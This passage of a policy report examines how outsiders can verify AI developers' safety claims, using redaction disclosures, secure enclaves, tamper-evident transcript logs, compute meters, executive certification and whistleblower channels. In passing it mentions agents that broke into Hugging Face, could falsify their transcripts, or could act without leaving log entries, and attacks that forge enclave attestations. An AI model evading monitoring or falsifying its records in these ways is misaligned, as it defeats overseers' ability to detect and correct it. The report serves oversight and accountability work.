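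Under the approach to redaction it published in October, METR can say whether a company removed anything and whether any finding depends significantly on the removed material. METR's November report also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information, but METR said the table and notes in the text covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

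These disclosures are valuable because readers who know that evidence is missing can put less weight on the conclusion. They also let readers compare reports. METR stated in the Frontier Risk Report that, except where noted, companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The November statement is a clear warning that much more is missing.

A statement about redactions, however, covers only what a company removed from a text, not any evidence it left out from the start. In its updated review of Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR noted that Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions but had relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and a staff survey. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

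A public version can also omit some of the company's own doubts. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. Publicly, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, its central estimate was just below 2. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess, but readers couldn't tell from it how close that guess was to 2. METR could point this out only because it had read the private version, so access is useful even when a company limits publication.

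### How to weigh a conclusion whose evidence is hidden

After Anthropic's redactions, METR's public case relies heavily on an index of test scores. Bot Mutiny reports that this index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. The figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the data, and it was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. This evidence alone gives readers reason to accept that progress had accelerated, but less reason to accept that it had doubled. To accept a stronger conclusion, they have to trust METR's reading of what Anthropic removed.

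How much readers have to trust an assessor who has seen redacted evidence depends on the kind of evidence. An assessor who reports a simple count only has to read the records correctly and tell the truth. But METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it together. Another competent team might have drawn a different conclusion from the same material. A judgement based on hidden evidence therefore deserves less trust than a simple count of hidden records.

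The assessor's record matters too. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer has a serious undisclosed case of misbehaviour. An assessor reads transcripts that the public can't see and reports no such case. Suppose the assessor would correctly clear 95% of developers without one. If the assessor would also wrongly clear 20% of developers with a serious case, the reader's estimate should fall to about 8%. If a more lenient assessor would wrongly clear 60% of them, the estimate should fall only to about 21%. The two assessors could publish identical reports, so the reader has to judge them by their earlier work. METR gains some credibility from its May review, in which it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate.

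It also matters what the company gained by withholding the evidence. Some suspicion is reasonable if an assessor finds that a company's agents behave well and the company has withheld the transcripts. A company would normally want to release anything that contradicted a finding that its agents behave badly. METR's November conclusion is harder to classify, because rapid progress worries people concerned about safety but may please investors. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter to a committee of the UK Parliament, White (2026) wrote that Anthropic broadly agrees with the conclusions. White heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland. This agreement makes it less likely that METR misread the data, but it can't show whether Anthropic gave METR all the relevant data.

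### Whether a trusted assessor can replace publication

A financial auditor can approve a company's accounts without publishing every invoice, because accounting rules define what the accounts should look like. Cotra argues that nothing similar exists for the risk of losing control of AI, because there is no settled way to measure whether a system might undermine human control, and no shared understanding of what companies do to prevent this or how well it works. An assessor who calls a company's safeguards adequate is therefore giving an opinion rather than certifying that they meet a standard, and readers who can't see the evidence have little way to judge that opinion.

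Cotra wants assessors to work more like scientists, who propose hypotheses, test them and publish the results. This could help the industry develop the standards it lacks. Companies need to know one another's methods well enough to try them before they can agree on a standard, and they learn about these methods mainly from publications. Private sharing between competitors is legally and socially difficult. Publication would also bring in scientists from outside the companies. These scientists would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but stand to gain much less than employees from rapid development, so they might want to give up more speed for safety.

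Cotra accepts that some secrecy is unavoidable. Cotra and the other investigators of the Hugging Face break-in described their methods but did not publish their prompts or code. Cotra still thinks a careful reader of their report can interpret the incident about as well as Cotra can. A careful reader of METR's November assessment cannot interpret its findings nearly as well as METR can.

Anthropic replies that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It proposes instead to give evaluators deep access and have them share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. Three weeks after Anthropic set out this position, METR's assessment appeared with most of its key evidence missing. White accepted that the redactions make it hard for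 others to verify METR's work, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

Anthropic's position is most convincing for questions with a definite answer. If METR searched a random sample of transcripts and confirmed that Anthropic had counted the cases in it correctly, most readers would not need to see the transcripts. But whether Anthropic's monitoring is good enough is a matter of judgement, and Cotra is right that one assessor's private view of it isn't an adequate substitute for evidence.

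Anthropic's reason for the November redactions would justify far fewer redactions in a report on misbehaviour. Detailed evidence about how a company speeds up its research is valuable to competitors almost by definition. But an assessor can usually show that an agent misused a password without revealing how the company trained the agent.

### Options between secrecy and full publication

A developer and an assessor do not have to choose between publishing everything and publishing only a verdict.

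| Option | What the public gets | Who can check the hidden evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Counts, ranges and paraphrases | The assessor |
| Delayed release | The conclusion now and the evidence later | The assessor at first, then everyone |
| Disclosure to government only | The conclusion, and perhaps officials' opinion of it | The assessor and officials |
| Neutral ruling on redactions | Whatever the neutral party sees no good reason to hide | The assessor and the neutral party |

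Summaries are quick and work well for simple facts. An assessor could report 40 confirmed cases in a million runs, three of them severe, without publishing any transcripts. But whoever writes a summary decides what to leave out, and "not yet by a factor of 2" shows how much an omission can change the reader's impression. The assessor should therefore write the summary, and the developer should only be able to correct errors and request redactions.

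Delayed release suits trade secrets because many of them lose their value as developers replace their models. A contract could require the evidence to be published 12 months after the report, except for private data and anything that would still help an attacker. Readers could then check whether the assessor had judged the evidence well and decide how much to trust the next report. However, the delay makes the evidence much less useful for decisions about current models, and the developer must not be able to extend it whenever the evidence is embarrassing.

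Disclosure to government would let people with legal powers act on evidence that the public can't see. Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to learn more about METR's November assessment. White replied a week later that Anthropic could provide neither the unredacted report nor the omitted information. A committee of politicians may not be the best group to trust with trade secrets, but White did not offer a private briefing or suggest that AISI, which already works with Anthropic on the safety of its models, check the evidence on the committee's behalf. In the United States, Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full report and supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper to subpoena Anthropic. Officials would also need the time and expertise to understand the evidence, and the public would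 have to trust them as well as METR.

A neutral party could settle disputes over particular redactions, much as a judge reads a document in private before deciding whether one side may withhold it. The developer would explain what harm publication would do, and the assessor would explain why readers need the passage. METR has done part of this for Anthropic's own reports. It compared the redacted and unredacted drafts of the first one and judged the redactions justified (METR, 2025). In November, however, Anthropic redacted METR's text, and no third party judged whether it had removed too much.

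A developer might refuse to let anyone else decide whether its most valuable secrets stay redacted. It could still accept a weaker arrangement in which it makes the final decision, but a neutral party publishes how many redactions it reviewed and how many it considered unjustified. That party would need enough technical knowledge to recognise a real trade secret, and neither the developer nor the assessor should be able to choose or dismiss it alone.

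## Secure enclaves and attestation of monitoring coverage

A developer may accept that outsiders should check its agents' transcripts but refuse to let them read any. A secure enclave could allow such a check. It is a hardware-protected area of a computer, designed so that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter its contents. An assessor's program could search the transcripts inside the enclave and send out only the totals. Related techniques could show whether the developer supplied every transcript it stored, and whether its agents did anything that left no transcript. Companies have piloted enclaves for testing models, but none appears to have let an outsider use one to search its agents' transcripts.

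### Searching transcripts that no outsider reads

Most of these techniques rely on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint, often 32 bytes long, that a standard formula computes from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one letter in the file gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how an evaluator can test a company's secret model with secret questions. With small changes, the same steps would work for transcripts:

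1. The developer and the assessor agree on an analysis program, including the AI reviewer it uses and what it may output. The developer can supply invented transcripts in the right format, so that the assessor can write and test the program without seeing real ones.
2. One of them starts an enclave and loads the program. Whoever starts the enclave can switch it off, but gets no other special power over it.
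3. The chip computes a hash of each layer of software as it loads. It then signs the hashes with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it. This is called remote attestation. Both sides check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed on.
4. The developer sends the transcripts in encrypted form. Only the enclave can decrypt them, and the chip keeps everything in the enclave's memory encrypted with a temporary key.
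5. The program runs, and only the agreed outputs leave, perhaps the number of transcripts searched and the number flagged. The enclave then shuts down, and the chip destroys the temporary key.

In step 3, each side also sends a fresh random number for the chip to include in what it signs, so nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one. The hashes are useful only if the assessor can rebuild the software from its source code and get the same values. Otherwise the assessor knows that some fixed program is running, but not which one.

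The assessor may want to hide part of the program, such as the instructions for its AI reviewer, so that the developer can't prepare for them. The developer will then worry that the hidden part copies transcripts out of the enclave. Trask and colleagues address this by letting hidden code call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data anywhere.

The outputs need similar care, because a written summary could repeat a password or a trade secret. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a prototype that records every report in a signed ledger before it leaves the enclave. In one test, the user whose data was in the enclave and the company that received the report retrieved identical text, and the report did not repeat the user's secret. A developer could use such a ledger to see exactly what an assessor had learned.

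### What the pilots cost and found

In a 2024 pilot, OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software, tested an enclave with Anthropic and the UK's AISI. They used stand-ins for confidential material: GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest writing, reviewing and approving the code.

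Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues measured the computing cost more carefully in *Attestable Audits* (2025). They ran three standard tests of 500 prompts each on a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, inside an Amazon enclave that could not use a graphics chip (GPU), which normally runs AI models. The last column below applies the speeds they measured to a 100,000-token transcript.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Time for one transcript |
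|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, with enclave | 1.84 | $5.80 | 15 hours |
| Ordinary processor, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 | 14 hours |
| GPU, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 | 8 minutes |

Using the enclave multiplied the cost of the work by about 2.2, mainly because it needed a larger rented machine. Running without a GPU multiplied the cost by roughly another 22, so the work cost about 48 times as much as on a GPU without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues also had to use a compressed model because of memory limits. It scored 51.4% on a knowledge test, against 58.9% for the uncompressed model. The researchers expected a version with an enclave-capable GPU to cost as little as five times the normal price.

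Google has since used such a GPU to let outsiders test one of its proprietary models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, inside an enclave. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced the tests in August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, used unreleased questions from the benchmark maker MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the questions or the responses.

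Trask and colleagues put the extra computing overhead at less than 5%, but they take that figure from engineers at Nvidia, which makes the chip, and report no measurement of their own. If it holds for reading transcripts, overhead is no longer a good reason to refuse an enclave review. They say the main obstacle is now the time people need for legal agreements and code review.

The pilot fell short of its design, and the evaluators had to trust Google more than the method should require. AVERI accepted some code that outsiders could not check, because Google would have had to rewrite much of the model's software to make all of it open to inspection. Outsiders also could not fully rebuild part of the operating system and compare the hashes. A Google service signed and verified the attestation on Google's cloud. An enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud company and the chip maker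 collude, but here the cloud company's own model was being tested.

The pilot also used a single GPU, and running an enclave across many GPUs is still future work. This limits transcript review less than testing of the largest models, because an AI reviewer can be small enough to run on one GPU, although a weaker reviewer will probably miss more misbehaviour. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on similar evaluations and hopes to use the results in voluntary standards.

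### A supervised room

A developer can also let a few people read its transcripts in a supervised room. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some information to only part of an audit team, on the company's premises and under a restrictive nondisclosure agreement. They point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled terms. The developer could supply the computers, ban phones and check the assessors' notes before they leave.

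An assessor can follow a lead more easily in a room than in an enclave. In a room, an assessor who finds a strange tool call can open the previous transcript, ask an engineer what the tool does and search for the same call elsewhere. In an enclave, each new question may need a new program and a new approval. Even at the pace of the 2024 pilot, which used very simple code, 20 questions would take about nine hours of approvals and discussion.

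People in a room can also check flags. AI reviewers raise many false alarms, and someone has to read the flagged transcripts to tell which flags are real. An enclave without human readers could still estimate the rate of common kinds of misbehaviour, but a person needs to check rare cases.

A secure enclave is better than human assessors for privacy and scale. An assessor can't forget a trade secret after reading it, and customers may object to any outsider reading their conversations, however strict the security. A program in the enclave can also search millions of transcripts, while a few people can read perhaps a few hundred.

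Developers could combine the two by having the enclave search all the transcripts and select which ones assessors read in the room. The enclave's signed result would list the selected transcripts, so the developer could not replace an embarrassing one with a harmless one.

But neither method shows that the developer has supplied all its transcripts. The enclave's signed result proves that a particular program searched a particular set of files, and a developer could leave the worst transcripts out of that set.

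### Committing to the transcripts in advance

To prevent transcripts from being quietly dropped or edited, outsiders can have the developer commit to them before anyone knows which ones will matter. Each time an agent finishes a run, a program computes the transcript's hash and adds it to an append-only log, in which nobody should be able to change or remove old entries. Each entry also contains the hash of the previous entry, so if someone changed an old entry, its hash would no longer match the one stored in the next entry.

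The developer could still rewrite the whole chain, so it has to give a summary to an outsider. A Merkle tree makes the summary very short. Suppose there are four transcripts, with hashes a, b, c and d. The program combines a and b and hashes the result to get ab, does the same with c and d to get cd, and then hashes ab and cd together to get the root. The root depends on every letter of all four transcripts. The developer sends only the root to the assessor.

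Months later the assessor asks to see the third transcript. The developer hands it over with the hashes d and ab. The assessor computes c from the transcript, combines it with d to get cd, combines that with ab, and compares the result with the root received earlier. If they match, this is the transcript the developer committed to. The assessor learns nothing about the contents of the other three. Even with a million transcripts, the developer would need only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, to prove that one of them was in the log.

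Websites already rely on this method. *Right to History* (2026) describes Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that covers billions of the certificates browsers use to check a website's identity.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a version for agents' actions. Each batch of actions has its own Merkle root M, and the program links the batches by computing

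Rₜ = H(Mₜ, Rₜ₋₁)

where H is the hash function, t is the number of the batch and R is the value that goes to the outsider. If somebody deletes a whole batch, the next value of R no longer fits.

In tests on artificial workloads, the system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and attempt to show different histories to different people, with no false alarms. It added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per action. Publishing the summaries on a public blockchain cost $2.30 per 100,000 actions, or about $230 for 10 million. A developer that had already agreed on an assessor could send the summaries to that assessor instead.

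The system encrypts each logged action with its own key, so a developer can decrypt some entries for an auditor without revealing the rest. However, it leaves out the agent's chain of thought, partly for privacy. A log meant to support monitoring would need to include it, because monitors catch more misbehaviour when they can read the chain of thought.

The log can also show which transcripts the monitor examined. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes an enclave that signs a statement confirming that a particular safety program ran on a particular input and response. A developer could run its monitor in such an enclave and store the signed statement for each transcript with its log entry. If 990,000 of 1,000,000 log entries had signed statements, the monitor would have covered 99% of the logged runs.

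The assessor then draws random entries and asks the developer to open them. If the developer had lost or altered 1% of its transcripts, a draw of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

A developer that sends one summary a day has up to a day to change that day's transcripts without leaving a trace, and so does an agent with access to them. Hourly summaries would shorten this period but not remove it.

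### Activity that never reached the log

A log of this kind protects only the entries it contains. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their system does not guarantee that every action reaches the recorder. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves that better signatures can't solve this problem.

The proof compares two possible histories. In the first, a company's agents carry out 1,000 runs in March, all harmless and all logged. In the second, the same 1,000 runs take place, but one further agent misuses a password without leaving a log entry. The signed log is identical in both histories, and every hash matches. A method that reads only the log must return the same result for both, so if it confirms that March was free of misbehaviour, it is wrong in the second history. It can only return that the claim is undecidable.

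A developer's claim that its agents broke no rules is much easier to disprove than to confirm. One authentic record of a violation disproves it, even if the developer has lost half its other records. To confirm the claim, an assessor needs a record that the developer did not write and that would show any action missing from the developer's logs. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a mail server that delivered four emails from an agent's account when the agent's signed log contains only three.

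In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that agents' records usually have no independent counterpart. They examined 16 widely available harnesses, the software that passes messages between a model and its tools, and in all 16 the harness was the only writer of the record. When they made one harness write false records in 28 runs, its hash chain passed verification every time.

Records can also be incomplete without tampering. In 19 of 28 runs, an unmodified copy of one popular harness left out tool calls that the model had made. The harness had rejected the model's message and recorded neither the message nor the rejection, and nothing in the saved record suggested a gap.

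When Dai and colleagues altered one detail in each of 115 records, groups of three human readers, deciding by majority vote, noticed only 37% of the changes. It worked much better to keep a separate ledger of what passed between the harness and the model, and of what the agent did on the computer, and compare it with the records. Comparing the two in both directions exposed 64 of 66 alterations in one set of runs and wrongly flagged none of 84 unaltered records.

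The developer would normally control both the transcripts and the ledger. A ledger that agents can't write to protects the developer against its own agents. To protect outsiders against the developer as well, someone else has to hold the ledger or at least receive regular hashes of it.

### Comparing the log with a meter

A second record of everything agents do would be as sensitive as the transcripts. A meter of computing use reveals far less, and an agent can't act without using a model, which takes computing power. An assessor can therefore compare the amount of activity in the monitoring records with the amount the computers performed:

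unexplained share = (metered use − recorded use) ÷ metered use

Suppose a meter shows that a company's internal agents processed 10 trillion tokens in a month, but its monitoring records account for only 9.2 trillion, leaving 0.8 trillion, or 8%, unexplained. If an average run uses a million tokens, that is 800,000 runs that may have gone unmonitored.

The gap may have an innocent explanation, such as runs that crash before the company stores a transcript, or computers that process the same text twice. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example from training, where chips often repeat calculations to save memory. A company could truthfully declare a training run of 10²⁵ operations when its chips had performed 1.5 times as many. If our developer can show from error records that crashed runs used 0.3 trillion tokens, and can also show that repeated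 processing used 0.4 trillion, only 0.1 trillion, or 1%, remains unexplained.

Logging errors can also make the totals match more closely than they should. If the developer accidentally logged 0.5 trillion tokens twice, the true gap would be 1.3 trillion. The assessor should match individual runs where possible, and check for logged runs with no metered use as well as metered use with no log.

A company-wide meter can show that a whole team or group of computers is outside monitoring, but it is poor at detecting a single missing incident. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. If each had used 5 million tokens, the attack would have used 3.5 billion, or 0.035% of a company-wide total of 10 trillion. A meter with a 1% error could not detect that the attack was missing from the log. Separate meters for each group of computers would help. If the test computers had processed 50 billion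 tokens that week, the same missing runs would be 7% of their total.

The meter also has to be independent. A developer that rents computers could ask the cloud company for usage records, but some developers own their data centres. Researchers have proposed several solutions, mostly for checking international agreements on AI training:

- *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests meters inside the chips that count computing activity and sign their readings.
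- *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that a secure processor issue a receipt for each job, and that the receipts add up to the data centre's total capacity, including time when chips were idle.
- Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe outside sensors such as power meters, and devices that intercept the data passing between chips. Inspectors would re-run part of the declared work to check that it matched.

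Baker and colleagues say that many of these technologies do not exist yet or have not been tested thoroughly. They expect the technical ones to remain possible to evade until researchers make substantial progress. Power meter readings are also hard to convert into token counts, because the electricity needed for a trillion tokens depends on the model and the length of its inputs. An 8% error in that conversion could hide the whole gap in the example.

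### When the developer owns the hardware

Enclaves are meant to protect data even from the owner of the machine. The owner is usually a cloud company with little reason to attack its customers, but when an enclave is used to check an AI developer's reports, the owner may be the developer itself, which could have a reason to attack the enclave to hide misbehaviour.

In 2025, researchers disclosed two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that use a device placed between a memory module and its slot. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the TEE.fail device cost under $1,000. Researchers used it to extract secret keys, in some cases the keys that sign attestations, from fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy. They could then also bypass the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. A developer with an attestation-signing key could run any program and produce a valid-looking attestation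 that the agreed program had found nothing.

According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), both attacks work because the chips always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way, and a full fix requires new hardware. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue fixes for TEE.fail. *TEE Anchor* adds that machines in closely guarded data centres are harder to attack in this way. That reassures a cloud company's customers, but gives an assessor little reassurance if the guards work for the developer.

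Guards are not a complete defence. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted a root secret from one generation of AMD server chips.

Enclaves are still useful for checking AI companies despite these attacks. Forging an attestation would be deliberate fraud, and the employees who took part could expose it. Most of the known failures in developers' reports came from missed records and misunderstandings, which an enclave running an agreed program would help to catch. But an attestation from the developer's own machine can't rule out deliberate deception by the developer.

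Assessors could instead use a neutral cloud company, or a small group of computers that both sides physically secure. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from different manufacturers. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of breaking each of two enclaves, independently. Compared with using one enclave, the chance of faking the full result falls from 5% to 0.25%, but the chance of leaking the transcripts rises from 5% to almost 10%. A second enclave would therefore give outsiders more confidence in the result, but the added risk of a leak would give the developer another reason to refuse the audit.

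Even with a perfect enclave, attestation would show which code the computer loaded, but not whether the code is correct (*AMD SEV-SNP*, 2026). Receipts from a monitor have the same limit. Proof that a monitor had read every transcript would not have closed the gaps in monitoring that outside tests found at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026.

An authentic record can also be false. If an agent falsifies its transcript before the log stores the hash, as agents in the Hugging Face incident could have done, every later check will confirm that the false version is the original. The program that writes the log should therefore record messages and tool outputs somewhere the agent can't reach.

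### A signed statement by an executive

Attestation can also mean a statement that a responsible person signs. The best-known model is the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify that, to their knowledge, its annual and quarterly reports contain no important falsehood or misleading omission. They must also state that they are responsible for the company's financial controls, have evaluated them, and have told the auditors about any serious weaknesses. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can face up to 20 years in prison. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on the controls.

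An AI developer's chief executive could similarly certify that the company had monitored a stated share of its agents' activity and had disclosed every gap it knew of. Such a statement can cover matters that hardware cannot measure. For example, a chip can prove that a program searched a million transcripts, but not that managers knew of no others. An executive who lies about this may go to prison.

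The risk of prosecution will also lead a chief executive to seek written assurances from managers before signing, and those managers will want to know whether the monitor really covers the test computers. These inquiries might have found the transcripts that Anthropic's first scan of its security tests missed.

Penalties for false certificates also make concealment more expensive. In the earlier example of a $20 million incident, concealment paid whenever the chance of exposure was below 20%. If the penalties doubled the cost of exposure, concealment would pay only when that chance was below 10%.

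Executives who are liable only for what they know have a reason to avoid finding out. Sarbanes–Oxley partly deals with this by making executives responsible for internal controls and requiring them to evaluate those controls. Executives who sign a certificate for AI monitoring would need the same duty, for example to test the monitor and compare its records with a meter's readings before signing.

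The wording must also be specific enough to disprove, and a claim like "We monitor our internal agents" would be nearly impossible to disprove. Zhao and colleagues argue that a checkable claim has to specify the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and the rule for deciding whether the claim is true. For example, an executive could certify that a named version of the monitor read every run on the company's test computers in March. The executive could cite the signed receipts and the cloud company's usage records as evidence, and state that any run without a receipt makes the claim false.

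Developers already give less formal assurances. OpenAI attested that it had removed nothing from the transcripts it gave the Hugging Face investigators, and its agreement with Apollo requires a formal attestation before Apollo can publish information it has only from staff. A false assurance would put the company's reputation at risk, which is a much weaker deterrent than personal criminal liability.

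An executive's signed statement and a technical attestation work best together. The statement covers activity that no log records, and the attested log and meter give investigators a way to catch a false statement. Without that evidence, the chance of exposure may be so low that even a severe penalty deters little.

### What is in use and what is only proposed

The techniques differ widely in how ready they are. The table shows their status in early December 2026.

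| Technique | Status |
|---|---|
| Enclaves and remote attestation | Cloud companies sell them |
| Testing a company's secret model in an enclave | Piloted with one Google model |
| Searching a developer's transcripts in an enclave | Apparently not yet tried |
| Reading transcripts on the developer's premises | In use, as in the Hugging Face investigation |
| Tamper-evident public logs | In wide use for website certificates |
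| Tamper-evident logs of agents' actions | Research prototypes |
| Signed proof that a safety program ran | Research design |
| Comparing monitoring records with an independent meter | Proposed |
| Executives' certificates with criminal penalties | Required for US listed companies' accounts, only an idea for monitoring coverage |

A technique that works in ordinary business may fail as a check on an unwilling company. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated 20 ways to oversee AI models in use and found that 15 already had a basis in commercial technology, but were ready only if the company running the model cooperated. None of the 20 was adequate against a highly capable state.

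A cooperative developer could start lodging hashes of its transcripts almost immediately. It would not have to show anyone a transcript or decide yet who may read them, and the cost would be trivial. If it waits until next year, the hashes can't prove that nobody altered this year's transcripts in the meantime.

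## Testimony from employees and whistleblower channels

Employees may know things that a developer's logs don't show. A signed log can show that a program read a million transcripts, but not why a manager left one team's agents out of the monitoring. An engineer may remember who switched off a monitor, a reviewer may have escalated a case that managers then dropped, and someone who helped answer an assessor's questions may know that an answer was false.

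Constantin (2026), for example, reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly replied that tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This account is third-hand, because Constantin takes it from a letter by members of Congress, who cite The New York Times, but it fits the known gap in OpenAI's monitoring of the tests that led to the break-in. No agent's transcript would have contained the warning or the reply. They matter because better checks can help a company that overlooked a gap, but won't solve the problem if its executives knew about the gap and carried on.

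### Where an employee can take a concern

An employee who knows that a published report is wrong can tell the company, a regulator, an outside assessor or the public.

| Recipient | What the recipient can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Search all the records and fix the problem quickly | The managers who receive the report may have caused the problem |
| A regulator | Demand documents and seek penalties | Officials may lack the time or expertise to judge a technical claim |
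| An outside assessor | Compare the claim with transcripts and monitoring records | The assessor depends on the company for access, and the employee has little legal protection |
| The public, usually through a journalist | Put pressure on a company that has ignored other warnings | Readers can't see the records, and the employee risks dismissal or a lawsuit |

The two OpenAI employees told the company, which was not enough if the account is right. Going public can have more effect. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported that US lawmakers called for new rules in September after an Anthropic researcher publicly warned about AI escaping human control. But a general warning does not help anyone check a particular figure in a risk report.

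For verifying a developer's report, an assessor is often the best person for an employee to tell, because a specific allegation shows where to look in millions of records. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI limits what Apollo can publish from conversations with staff, but a conversation can still give it a lead.

### Legal protection in December 2026

Suppose a developer reports that it monitored 99% of its agents' runs last year, and an employee knows that managers had seen a figure of 80%. Whether the law protects the employee for revealing this depends on where they work, what their job is and whom they tell.

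California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This probably covers an engineer who monitors agents for misbehaviour, but not a recruiter who comes across an incriminating email. The employee can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in the protected group who has authority to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

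The false 99% figure would probably qualify, because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. The employee would have to connect the monitoring to catastrophic risk, which is easier for agents that can access model weights than for agents that edit spreadsheets. An incomplete report would qualify if the omission made it misleading. If the company had failed to find an incident, its report would probably not break the rule, which exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

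SB 53 also requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous internal channel. The company must give the reporting employee monthly updates on its investigation, and must normally share reports with its officers and directors every quarter. Anonymity offers little protection if only a few people knew about the problem. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. Employees outside the protected group can still use California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of suspected lawbreaking to the government or to a manager. SB 53 made that law more useful by making some false statements about AI risk illegal.

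In the European Union, the whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects many more people than SB 53 does, including contractors, trainees, job applicants and former employees, if they learned of the breach through work and had reasonable grounds to believe it was true. They can report to an authority without first telling the company, and can go public if the authority does not act in time, usually within three months, or if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger. The European AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously, and officials can send them follow-up questions.

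Under the EU rules, the 99% figure would most clearly qualify if the developer gave it to the AI Office, which can seek a fine for misleading information. If the figure appeared only in a blog post, the employee would need grounds to believe that the false figure or the missing monitoring breached another duty under the Act. The same test would apply to an incomplete report. Member states implement the directive through their own laws, so it is likely to help an employee in Dublin much more than one in San Francisco.

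The United States has no federal law written for AI whistleblowers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025, is still a proposal. It would protect employees and contractors who tell federal agencies, Congress or their own managers about violations of federal law involving AI, or about a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The Act would cover disclosures about a false or incomplete monitoring report only if the report involved such a violation or failure. Using the 99% figure to mislead investors might qualify, but securities law already protects people who report such fraud to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

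In August 2026, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch urged Congress to expand the current proposals for AI whistleblower protection in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. In September, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and its allies wrote to the Senate to demand binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits, but mentioned whistleblower protections only among other measures that deserved attention.

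None of these measures clearly protects an employee who takes a concern to an outside assessor such as METR. But the EU directive lets a company appoint a third party to run its internal reporting channel, so a developer could solve much of this problem in Europe by appointing its assessor.

### Exit agreements and company policies

Before these laws, contracts could keep even former employees quiet. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who was leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, although this put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk. Sayidali and colleagues recount that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which complained that broad confidentiality agreements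 stopped them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because they protect people who report illegal acts, and the risks the signatories feared were not yet illegal.

A secret promise not to criticise a company is particularly bad for verification. Outsiders may take former employees' silence as a sign that a published safety claim is sound, without knowing that those employees had agreed not to dispute it.

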